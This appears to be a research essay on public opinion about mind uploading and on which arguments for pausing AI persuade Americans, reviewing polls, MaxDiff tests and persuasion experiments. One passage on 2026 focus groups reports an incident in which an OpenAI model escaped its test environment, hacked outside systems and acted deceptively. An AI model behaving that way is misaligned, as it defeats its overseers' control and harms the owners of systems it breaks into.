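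On average, people don't find mind uploading revolting. When the researchers asked how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions felt, the average answer was between 2.7 and 2.9 on a scale from one to seven. But people who are easily disgusted by sex disapprove of uploading more than others do. Disgust at germs and dirt made no difference, which counts against the idea that people were reacting to machines crawling through the bloodstream. The researchers suggest that treating the mind or soul as an object is what bothers people, but they didn't test this.

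In the first library study, the scientist's mind went into a computer, a humanlike robot, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and approval did not differ significantly among the four versions. The group concluded that people object to moving the mind, wherever it goes. But only about 40 people read each version, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

In the second library study, participants read a story in which the scientist swallowed the machines in a capsule. In some versions, his heart then stopped, and in others only his brain did. Some versions also described how he felt once he was inside the computer. None of these details noticeably changed approval, so adjusting them is unlikely to make a campaigner's unpopular message more popular.

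### Death, religion and the soul

Uploading might appeal to people who fear dying. In the second library study, a one-point rise in anxiety about death was associated with 0.15 points more approval, which the researchers took as a sign that people see uploading as a way to extend life. The evidence for this is weak, because the association shrank to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for sexual disgust.

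Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemn suicide approved more of uploading, which would suggest that they don't regard the scientist as killing himself. This result is doubtful because the paper describes the suicide scale inconsistently. It calls the scale a measure of condemnation, but all four of its statements accept suicide in some form, and the paper says that higher scores mean greater approval. If higher scores do mean greater approval, then it was people who accept suicide who approved more of uploading. The effect also disappeared once the analysis included people's wider moral values.

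Religion is a more serious obstacle in the United States than in Finland. Americans who were more religious disapproved more of mind uploading, even after the researchers controlled for science fiction and concern for purity. Religious Finns also disapproved more, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for concern for purity and respect for authority. The researchers note that Finland is one of the most secular Western countries, so being religious may not mean the same thing there. The American result is more relevant to a US campaign, but it comes from a single study of 268 people.

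Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) later looked more closely at belief in a soul, surveying 1,007 people about the afterlife and "existential mattering", the sense that one's own existence matters. People were least likely to approve of uploading if they believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that they mattered. Somebody who expects to survive death anyway has less to gain from a digital copy, and may doubt that a copy would have a soul. The prospect of living longer would probably do little to persuade such a person.

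A 2021 paper by the same group, based on the same 1,007 people, linked approval to utilitarian views, a tendency to judge actions by their consequences, and to Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain. The link to Machiavellianism is awkward for the upload rationale, which relies on uploaded people having good motives. Approving of a scientist in a story is different from wanting to be uploaded, so the link doesn't show that volunteers would be manipulative, and anyone running such a project could screen them. But a hostile journalist could still use it against the rationale.

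The link with utilitarianism is more encouraging for advocates, because the upload rationale is based on consequences and may feel natural to people who judge actions by their consequences. People who think uploading violates something sacred have less reason to be persuaded by its benefits.

The 2018 researchers also noticed that many advocates of uploading gather on LessWrong, an online forum devoted to improving human reasoning, so they tested whether enjoying analytical thinking predicts approval of uploading. It did, but the effect disappeared once they controlled for concern about purity. If this holds more generally, people who are comfortable with uploading may differ from others less in how carefully they reason than in lacking a common intuition against it. They could easily underestimate how strange the idea sounds to everyone else.

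The 2018 studies were exploratory, so their results are tentative. The group tested many traits without specific predictions and discarded several results as flukes because they didn't reappear. That was sensible in general, but one of the discarded results did appear in both library studies, where people who cared more about preventing harm approved less of the scientist. It didn't appear among the Americans or the students, so it may well be a fluke. If it is real, some people see uploading as a danger in itself, and offering it as a way to make AI safe would give them another worry.

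### Does the purpose matter?

Polls on brain implants show that people's reactions to a technology can depend greatly on what it is for. Implants are a much milder intervention than uploading, but they also connect the mind to a machine, and far more people have been asked about them.

In November 2021, Pew Research Center surveyed about 10,000 US adults on computer chips in the brain. Most favoured using the chips to help paralysed people move (77%) and to treat mental decline in old age (64%). But when asked about widespread use of chips to process information much faster and more accurately, only 13% thought it would be good for society, and 56% thought it would be bad. The first two questions asked whether people favoured a use, while the third asked about its effect on society, so the gap between 77% and 13% exaggerates how much the chips' purpose matters. But the gap is too large to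 come only from this difference in the questions.

Reluctance to use an implant for enhancement predates the 2021 survey. In 2016, Pew asked about a chip that would improve concentration and thinking, and 66% of adults said they wouldn't want one. In 2021, 78% said the same about the chip for faster thinking.

On this evidence, the most popular case for uploading would be a medical one, such as saving people with a fatal disease. But the upload rationale relies on uploads who think faster or better than ordinary people, which is closer to what the unpopular chip offered. Advocates could reply that the purpose is to protect everyone, not to give a few people an advantage. Pew didn't ask about enhancement for that purpose, so its results can't show whether the reply would persuade people.

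People may also like the promised benefits of uploading but dislike uploading itself. Most adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey saw ending disease, ageing and death as a good reason to build superhuman AI. The AIMS question with arguments on both sides included longer lives without biological disease as a benefit of uploading, yet Americans in the same survey mostly opposed it. Both results make sense if people want to live longer in their own bodies.

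### The trouble with Prolific samples

Laakasuo's group recruited its 1,007 participants through the survey platform Prolific. A recent comparison suggests that Prolific's users may think about AI differently from other Americans.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two groups' answers to the main AIMS survey at the end of 2024. One group was 1,510 Americans recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. The other was the institute's usual kind of sample, 1,099 adults from Ipsos and other panels chosen to match the census on more characteristics. The answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the other sample.

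The 82% is less serious than it sounds because, with more than 2,600 people in total, even a gap of a few points can be statistically significant. The number of differences is therefore a poor measure of their size. The other sample is also an imperfect standard, since it too comes from commercial panels and almost half of its members had household incomes above $100,000, compared with 39% in the census figures.

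Some differences between the samples probably make uploading look more popular on Prolific than it is. Religious people and those who believe in an afterlife approve less of uploading, and 36% of people on Prolific had no religion, compared with 22% in the other sample. The Prolific group was also more liberal, saw less risk in AI, and was more likely to have held a conversation with a robot or AI (64% compared with 29%).

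Laakasuo's group mainly wanted to know which traits go together, and an unusual sample distorts that less than it distorts estimates of how common each trait is. If belief in a soul makes people disapprove of uploading, it should do so among Prolific users too, even if fewer of them hold that belief. The relationship could still be stronger or weaker in the wider population, as the contrast between religious Americans and religious Finns shows.

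Adjusting for age, income or politics may not fix the problem. Pauketat and colleagues found that demographic differences explained only 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI, and that adjusting for them would have widened the gap for several other attitudes. The 2023 Rethink Priorities poll used Prolific and found less support for a pause than YouGov did. If Prolific users worry less about AI for reasons that demographics don't capture, the poll's adjusted figure of 51% was probably a little low.

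Pauketat and colleagues warn that a message that persuades a Prolific sample may do worse with the general public, partly because so many Prolific users aren't religious. Messages about uploading are especially likely to have this problem.

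## Which arguments for restraining AI persuade people in message tests?

In the main published ranking of reasons for restraining AI, arguments about jobs came first, children second and human extinction last. The ranking only compares arguments with one another, so it can't show whether any of them changed anyone's mind. Randomised experiments show that warnings of catastrophe change some beliefs, but there is much less evidence that any argument gets people to act.

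A message test shows people different arguments and measures which ones change their opinions or willingness to act. A poll measures what people already think, although its wording can influence their answers. The most informative message tests assign people to messages at random and give one group no message. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so if people who read about job losses support regulation more than people who read nothing, the message is probably the reason. Other tests ask people to compare messages, or record their reactions as they listen. These tests help campaigners choose between drafts, but they rely on people's own sense of what persuades them.

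### Jobs first, extinction last

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to do something about AI, such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the danger that AI wipes out humanity).

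The test used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message a little over three times on average. A message scores zero if people choose it as the most compelling about as often as the least compelling.

The message on jobs scored highest, the one on children came second, and the one on weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that it came last in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it was second from bottom in some groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

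A computer chose the messages at random, so the jobs theme's top score wasn't the result of its messages appearing more often or beside weaker rivals. But every respondent saw messages on all the themes, so there was no control group, and the scores don't measure how much a message persuaded anyone. Each round also produces one "best" and one "worst" message, so some theme has to finish last even if all six are persuasive, and the top theme could finish first without persuading anyone to sign anything.

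Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for its theme. Better messages on extinction might have scored higher, though probably not high enough to win, since theme mattered more than style in the results.

Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to do badly. But they had already made a psychological case against such messages, arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They present the test as confirming this case, though they acknowledge having no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect opinion about AI.

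The explanation about death fits the results badly. Messages about children did well, and people in the focus groups kept mentioning two teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. Familiarity seems a better explanation, since people know what a war or a suicide is but have no experience of superintelligence.

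A different kind of test supports the result on children. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. They described a candidate to each respondent, with a randomly chosen party and position on one AI policy. Both Trump and Harris voters were more likely to support candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Toscano and Stone advise caution about how people say they would vote, and liability is a far milder policy than a pause.

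One message test showed people quotations without naming the speakers. Pope Leo's call for AI's builders to develop moral discernment won 60% agreement, and Senator Josh Hawley's charge that AI works against the working man won 44%. The Pope asks for so little that few people would object, while Hawley makes an accusation, so the gap doesn't show that moral appeals persuade more people than economic ones.

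### Warnings do change some beliefs

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction make people take that risk more seriously. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some people read five headlines and short summaries about existential risk. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

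The headlines on existential risk modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The result was weaker on a ten-point scale. People remained more worried about immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses, even just after reading about extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI is already causing, though critics of the safety rationale often argue that it does. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), points out that their result leaves open whether such talk diverts funding or regulators' attention. The experiments are still mildly reassuring for campaigners, because warning people about extinction probably won't make them care less about deepfakes or their jobs.

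Longer texts can have larger effects, but not necessarily on the belief a pause campaigner most needs readers to hold. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views, and found little effect. To check that reading could shift opinions at all, they gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks. The 97 people in that group's final sample came away with a much more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing.

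The results on loss of human control, the central danger in the safety rationale, were inconclusive, though a larger sample might have shown a change. The finding on safety testing is also less certain than it looks, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading and didn't compare the Doomsday readers with people who had read something neutral. The result on society is more reliable because they asked that question the same way both times.

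*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% at a talk and discussion at Harvard. The people who knew least about the subject tended to change their estimates most. But the audience had chosen to attend, and began far more worried about extinction than most Americans.

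Reading about everyday risks can also make people more cautious about AI. In a randomised experiment in May 2024, more than 3,000 Americans read a mock news article about AI's risks to jobs, health care, public safety and education, an article about its benefits in the same areas, or, in the control group, only a definition of AI. People who read about the risks agreed more strongly than the control group that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale. Their support for federal regulation was also 0.21 points higher. The article about benefits had no significant effect on either answer.

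The statement about scientists is closer to support for a pause than anything the other experiments measured. But the article combined several risks, so the experiment can't show which one made people more cautious. No published randomised test seems to have given people competing arguments for a pause and then measured their support for pausing.

### Why people reject the extinction claim

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An early survey found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* surveyed a new sample of 1,101 people about the statement that year and asked them to explain their answers. It sorted the comments of the 342 who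 disagreed by reason, with some comments counted under more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

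The wording of the statement probably produced some of the objections about priorities. Many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war ("It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote), but someone can reject that comparison and still think AI is dangerous and want the government to act. Others named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. People younger than the median age were more likely than older people to say that other priorities mattered more (43.3% to 27.8%).

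Some of the people who denied that AI would cause extinction were still worried about AI. One thought governments using AI against their own citizens were a greater danger than a rogue system. A campaigner who opens by warning of extinction may lose such a person, even though much of what the campaigner wants can be justified without that claim.

The belief that humans will stay in control of AI often rested on a misunderstanding. Several people wrote that AI can do only what someone has programmed it to do, which isn't true of modern systems. Explaining this might persuade some people, but Rethink Priorities didn't test that. It also warns that the reasons people give may be rationalisations, in which case answering them wouldn't change their minds.

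The comments are from 2023, and one commenter dismissed the danger because Siri couldn't reliably take dictation. "Not yet" is the objection that progress in AI is most likely to have weakened since then.

### An incident that made catastrophe believable

Two rounds of focus groups, held in late July and in August 2026, suggest how events can weaken it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the groups, which were made up of conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which parts of a script work.

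The July script tried to show that AI poses a catastrophic risk by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August groups met, details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked outside systems and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

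The script that worked with both sexes and both ideologies began with present problems, including jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then presented the incident as an emerging problem, described future catastrophes, and ended with six proposed rules. These included government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" for emergencies and tighter export controls on AI chips.

The script argues for guardrails, since none of the six rules is a pause. Most voters already prefer guardrails to a ban, and people in the July groups supported the rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner may not need to convince anyone that AI could be catastrophic to win support for guardrails, but probably would to win support for a halt, because people would have to give up more.

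Some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. This is encouraging for MIRI, which wants an international halt. Conservatives in general preferred specific rules to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy.

Focus groups are good for finding out why a message fails and what words people use to talk about a subject. They can't establish what share of the public a message would persuade, because they involve few people and participants hear one another's opinions. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or what scores the scripts received.

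The groups also can't prove that the incident made the difference. The August script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Either change could have helped. A proper test would give randomly chosen people the same script with and without the incident.

Dial tests in Britain point to another weakness of extinction warnings. *UK Compass*, a report based on a December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, tested five policy messages. The best ones named someone responsible, described a tangible consequence and proposed a clear remedy. The safety rationale has a clear remedy, but nobody has experienced the consequence it describes, and responsibility is spread across several companies and governments. A real incident gives campaigners a company to blame and a consequence that has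 already happened.

### Agreeing, caring and acting

Most Americans support an AI pause when pollsters tie it to safety or regulation, yet extinction came last in the MaxDiff test. Both results can be true because people can agree with an argument without caring much about it or acting on it.

Poll respondents can agree with many arguments without ranking them. In the Future of Life Institute survey, majorities accepted the risks of advanced AI as good reasons against it and its benefits as good reasons for it. In a MaxDiff test, people have to choose between arguments. Someone who thinks extinction is a good reason for a pause, but worries more about their daughter's job prospects, would add to the majority citing extinction in a poll but pick jobs in a MaxDiff test. Many supporters of a pause also have dangers other than extinction in mind.

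Caring about AI means ranking it above other concerns. Few voters do, even among those who think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct.

People also tend to see AI as a problem more for society than for themselves. Clearer Thinking found that 43% of its participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues would expect this to make people less likely to act, because they think personal relevance motivates people. That may be true of protest, but people can want a policy for other people's sake.

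The best evidence on whether opinions lead to action comes from an experiment on jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Most read a randomly assigned statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, while a control group read none. The pessimistic statement warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, the optimistic one promised new jobs and higher productivity, and the balanced one combined the two.

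In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

Warning people about job losses made them more likely to want government action, but not more willing to sign. It didn't make them more worried about losing their own jobs, so they seem to have been concerned about workers in general.

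Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Part of the gap may be due to the survey, which gave people the petition link only at the end. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match signatures to statements, so nobody knows whether the pessimistic statement led to more real signatures than the others. When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements' effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

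The randomised experiment is a reason to read the MaxDiff result narrowly. Jobs ranked first among messages that people thought would make them act, but in the experiment a message about jobs didn't even increase participants' stated willingness to sign. The two studies used different messages, and the second included Europeans, so they aren't perfectly comparable. Still, Trippenbach and colleagues found something similar in their own focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

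Average scores may also understate how well warnings of extinction recruit activists. Three per cent is a small share of a survey sample, but Battiston and colleagues calculate that it would mean 6.8 million signatures if the whole US population behaved the same way. A pause movement needs a committed minority as well as a sympathetic majority, and a message that fails to persuade most people could still move a few to volunteer their time. Trippenbach and colleagues note that warnings of extinction are what moved people in the AI safety community to act. They consider those people unusual, which is probably right, but activists usually differ from the general public. None of these tests measured which message produces the most committed supporters.

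### Transhumanist aims

None of the tests appears to have included mind uploading, human enhancement or any other transhumanist aim as a reason to restrain AI. Engagious came closest when it played its groups a script in favor of pressing ahead with AI. The script included claims of rapid gains in health and longevity, food production and the economy, and participants didn't believe many of these claims.

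They may still have liked the idea of a longer life, which appealed to most people in the Future of Life Institute's survey. But that survey asked whether the benefit would be worth having, not whether AI would deliver it. More modest promises also get more support. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed with a quotation from Altman about faster scientific progress. Opinion was almost evenly split, 32% to 31%, on the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation.

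Hopeful messages can also lose their appeal quickly. In the British dial tests, messages that offered a positive vision without a concrete plan or anyone responsible for it did well while people were listening. They did much worse once people had time to reflect, and they divided people along party lines.

In a LessWrong discussion of *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, one person argued that the most effective message would oppose both AI and transhumanism and accuse developers of wanting to play God. Another replied that loud moralisers aren't typical of the public, and suggested telling people that AI will take their jobs. The MaxDiff ranking gives some support to the message about jobs, but nobody seems to have tested the one opposing transhumanism.

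## What would naming uploads as the purpose do to support for a pause?

Nobody seems to have published a poll or experiment that gives people mind uploading as a reason for an AI pause, so any answer is an inference. Naming uploads would probably reduce support. Support might fall by a few points if campaigners offered uploading as a second reason after safety, by more if they made it the condition for ending the pause, and by the most if they gave no other reason. The evidence comes from one survey that asked the same people about both subjects, and from persuasion experiments on topics as distant from AI as railways and health checks.

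### How many supporters of a pause oppose uploading?

In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 69% of respondents supported a six-month pause and 59% opposed mind uploading. Those figures add up to 128%, so at least 28% of respondents must have held both views. At most 59% did, if every opponent of uploading also supported the pause. So between 41% (28/69) and 86% (59/69) of the pause's supporters opposed uploading.

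This arithmetic works only if both percentages are shares of the same group, but the 59% probably excludes people with no opinion. The table shows how the result changes if those people made up 10% or 16% of respondents, the ends of the estimated range for the survey's questions about bans.

| | As reported | 10% had no opinion | 16% had no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed uploading | 59% | 53% | 50% |
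| Supported the pause and opposed uploading | 28% to 59% | 22% to 53% | 19% to 50% |
| Share of pause supporters who opposed uploading | 41% to 86% | 32% to 77% | 28% to 72% |

These limits are approximate because Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* gives a margin of error of about three points. Pauketat and colleagues have made the data public, but nobody seems to have published the exact share.

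A reasonable guess is that a little over half of the pause's supporters oppose uploading. If opinions on the two subjects were unrelated, supporters would oppose uploading at the same rate as everyone else, which is 50% to 59%. But the two are probably related. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in the same data that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing or banning it. People who felt threatened by AI also tended to care less about how humans treat AIs, and the survey counted copies of human brains as AIs. Someone with both attitudes probably wouldn't favor uploading.

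The survey also shows a limit on how many people uploads could attract. Only the 31% who didn't already support the pause could be won over, and the likeliest recruits among them are those who don't oppose uploading. If opinions on the pause and on uploading were unrelated, the reported figures would mean that 41% of respondents supported the pause and opposed uploading. These are the supporters at risk. Another 18% would oppose uploading without supporting the pause, leaving 13% as likely recruits. The supporters at risk outnumber the likely recruits by 28 points, and this gap stays the same whatever the overlap between the two opinions, because each additional supporter at risk also means one more likely recruit. (On the lower estimates of opposition to uploading, the gap is 19 to 22 points.) In the 41% case, a campaign would have to win over likely recruits at about three times the rate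 at which it lost supporters at risk to break even.

### Why opponents of uploading might stay

Someone can dislike uploading and still support a pause that mentions it. A person who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone has the same reason to stop it whatever scientists do during the pause. They could support the pause now and fight over uploading later, much as Yudkowsky and Soares propose to do with people who reject human enhancement.

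Others may think that uploading will never work. They could treat a campaigner's hopes for it as harmless, or even welcome uploads as the condition for ending a pause, because they would expect the pause to last forever. That would suit many of the 30% in the Future of Life Institute's survey who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

The 41% to 86% is therefore the share of supporters whom uploads might put off. How many of them would stop supporting a pause depends on how mentioning uploads affects the rest of the message.

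### A weak reason can dilute a strong one

Adding weaker reasons to a campaign can make it less persuasive. Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" reasons*, tested this on real public campaigns. They showed 34 smokers either a US health agency's ten reasons to quit or only the two strongest. Smokers who read two reasons rated their inclination to quit at 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.9 for those who read all ten. Students were also less inclined to vote after reading ten reasons than after reading the best three. When the researchers asked other people which smoking list they would use in a campaign, 88% chose the longer one.

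The researchers' explanation is that people average the reasons they hear instead of adding them up, so a mediocre reason makes the whole case look worse. But adding weaker reasons doesn't always hurt a case. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) asked 123 young adults to read an advertisement for an annual health check. Everyone read one strong reason, that the check can detect disease early. Some also read three weak reasons, such as a free video about cholesterol, and others read three moderate ones, such as advice on diet. Approval averaged 3.6 out of 5 with the strong reason alone, 3.1 with the weak reasons added and 4.1 with the moderate ones.

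Weak reasons also reduced support for a new railway line and for renovating a swimming pool. In an experiment about a cultural centre, reasons the researchers meant to be weak increased support, apparently because readers thought they were fairly good. Across the four experiments, added reasons tended to increase support if people rated their strength at about three out of five or higher, and to reduce it if they rated their strength lower.

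Nobody seems to have published such a rating for uploading as a reason to pause AI. Many people would probably rate it poorly, since most of those with an opinion on uploading oppose it. A version that stressed longer lives might get better ratings, and a campaign could test this cheaply by surveying a few hundred people.

The evidence on AI itself is less clear. *When Less is More* reports three experiments, on subjects including AI regulation, that compared a strong argument with the same argument plus a weak one. Adding the weak argument seemed to reduce persuasion in the first experiment, but the second did not reproduce the result. In the third, a weak argument reduced persuasion when it went against what people already believed. If that holds for a pause, a weak argument would do the most damage among people who already oppose one, whom a campaign still has to win over.

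How much people care about the subject may matter too. Weaver and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which Petty and Cacioppo gave students arguments for a new university exam. Students who might soon have to take it found three strong arguments more persuasive than nine bad ones, but students who expected it in ten years found the nine bad ones more persuasive. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, so many might respond like the second group, and naming uploads might lose little support among them. Journalists and legislators' staff would read more closely, and they disproportionately affect a bill's chances.

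### Suspicion of the speaker

A second reason can also make listeners wonder what the speaker wants. *Mixed reasons, missed givings* (Feiler, Tost and Grant, 2012) examines donation requests that combine benefits to other people with benefits to the donor. In one experiment, university alumni were less likely to give when a request stressed both. The researchers argue that the mixture makes people notice the attempt to persuade them and resist it.

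A pause campaign would create a similar mixture if it promised people both humanity's survival and a longer life for themselves. It could avoid this by describing uploads only as alignment researchers. The comparison is loose, since donating costs people something and supporting a pause in a survey doesn't.

Listeners may also suspect that the campaigners have a personal stake. An activist who hopes to live for centuries inside a computer sounds more self-interested than one who is afraid of AI. Mentioning uploads would raise that suspicion immediately, but concealing an interest in them could do the campaign more harm in the long run. In *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007) tested campaigns that companies ran through groups with harmless-sounding names. The campaigns changed people's opinions at first. Once the researchers revealed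 who was behind them, the gains faded and people thought worse of the companies.

The participants in that experiment were 204 students who knew little about the issues, according to PR Watch's *Tracking the Front Group "Boomerang"*. Most people also know little about AI policy. But exposure would probably do less damage to a pause group that says nothing about uploads, because it isn't a corporate front, especially if danger really is its main reason. *Poisoning the Well* raises the possibility that exposing one deceptive group reduces trust in advocacy groups in general. An ordinary message test would miss all of these harms, because nobody exposes the group's silence about uploads during the survey.

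### An ending people don't want

People sometimes deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, found this in four studies, three on the environment and one on crime. In one, participants read a scientific statement about rising temperatures and then a policy for dealing with them. Duke Today (2014) reports that when the policy was a carbon tax or another regulation, 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement indicated. When the policy relied on the free market, 55% did. The policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs, but supporters of gun control showed a similar bias in the study on crime.

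Naming uploads as the condition for ending the pause could have the same effect. If people who find uploading repellent are told that the pause will last until uploaded researchers have made AI safe, they might decide that AI can't be so dangerous. This would hurt a campaign more than ordinary disagreement about the remedy, because it would weaken the belief in danger that the safety rationale depends on. Bullock and colleagues found that people who see less risk are less willing to restrict AI.

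The effect would probably be smaller than in the climate experiment. A carbon tax would cost people money fairly soon, whereas uploading is decades away and most people would never have to do it. A pause is also a form of regulation, so some Republicans may already be playing down the danger. Uploads would give a different group, including many religious people, a reason to do the same.

Campaigners who make uploading the condition for ending a pause also have to answer questions they could avoid if they only mentioned it in passing. Laakasuo raises several in *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), such as whether a digital brain could feel pain and whether switching one off would be comparable to homicide. Voters might also ask who would run the uploads. Campaigners would be unwise to propose AI companies, since only 23% of Americans trusted them to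 put safety over profits in 2023, according to Sentience Institute.

### What uploads could add

"Pause until when?" is an awkward question for pause campaigners, and MIRI's answer, that humanity's understanding must have changed drastically, is vague. Uploading gives people something definite to wait for, which might reassure those who fear that a temporary restriction will become permanent. British voters also responded well to messages with a concrete remedy.

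But a definite answer invites people to ask for a date, and a wait of more than twenty years would probably get less support than the pause "until stronger regulations are in place" in Verasight's poll. A campaign can be specific without mentioning uploads, by naming a safety test that companies must pass or a regulator that must be operating. Uploads are a better condition only for someone who thinks no test or regulator run by ordinary humans would be good enough, and few voters are likely to have reached that conclusion.

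Uploading could also make a pause sound more hopeful. In the AIMS supplement, excitement and awe were the positive feelings people reported most towards AI, even though most people wanted to slow it down. Sentience Institute suggests that they want slower development without a complete stop. They might prefer a pause that leads to another remarkable technology over one that only prevents a disaster.

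Science fiction fans are the obvious audience. In *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy (2025) surveyed 1,015 Americans and found more support for uploading among those who watch more science fiction. The audience may also be growing. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues found that attitudes to uploading have become significantly more favourable in the last few years, although awareness has hardly changed. But they introduced the subject through a website about two fictional uploaded characters, which may make people more favourable to the idea than a one-sentence description in a poll would.

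The appeal to people who fear death is weaker than it first appears. The Finnish experiments found only weak evidence that such people approve of uploading more than others do. Timing is a bigger problem. On Schons's optimistic date, someone who is 60 now would be about 80 when the first human emulation ran, and would still have to hope that the technology quickly became safe and affordable. Someone who fears death might reasonably prefer to press on with AI in case it cures ageing sooner. To change their mind, a campaigner would have to return to the safety rationale and convince them that superintelligence is likely to kill them first.

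Naming uploads might work better on people who already support a pause. Scientific American's *Winning Hearts with Weak Arguments* describes research by Akhtar, Paunesku and Tormala at Stanford, including an experiment before the 2012 presidential election, which found that weak arguments sometimes led supporters of a cause to do more for it than strong ones did. A message that lost a few points in a poll could therefore still motivate volunteers. That is a reason to discuss uploads at a meeting of committed supporters, but not much of a reason to put them on a leaflet.

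### Predictions for the three messages

Suppose that 65% of people support a pause when the only reason given is safety, which is close to what recent polls have found. The ranges below are judgements, because no formula can predict support for an AI treaty from the results of a railway experiment.

If campaigners added uploading as a second reason, support would probably end up between 60% and 65%, because listeners would still hear the whole safety argument and could ignore the part about uploading. In the swimming pool experiment, adding weak reasons reduced approval by 0.39 standard deviations, enough to lower 65% support to about 50%. But that experiment added four weak reasons rather than one, and few people have strong feelings about a swimming pool's lighting. Many people already have some opinion about whether AI is moving too fast, and one extra sentence is less likely to change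 it.

If uploads were the condition for ending the pause, support would likely be between 50% and 60%. The danger would still be the reason for the pause, so most supporters would have grounds to keep supporting it. But they could no longer ignore the uploads, because they would be agreeing to wait for them. Support would probably be lower if the condition included only an upload and not safe AI.

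A pause justified only by uploads would probably attract between 30% and 45% support. At most 41% of people with an opinion on uploading weren't against it, and some of those would rather have advanced AI soon. Support for the pause could still exceed the share who like uploading, because many Americans think AI is moving too fast and some would accept a pause for almost any reason. So a poll showing 40% support for this message would be poor evidence that the upload rationale had persuaded 40% of the public.

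### An experiment that would settle it

A researcher could test these predictions by randomly assigning people to read one of four messages:

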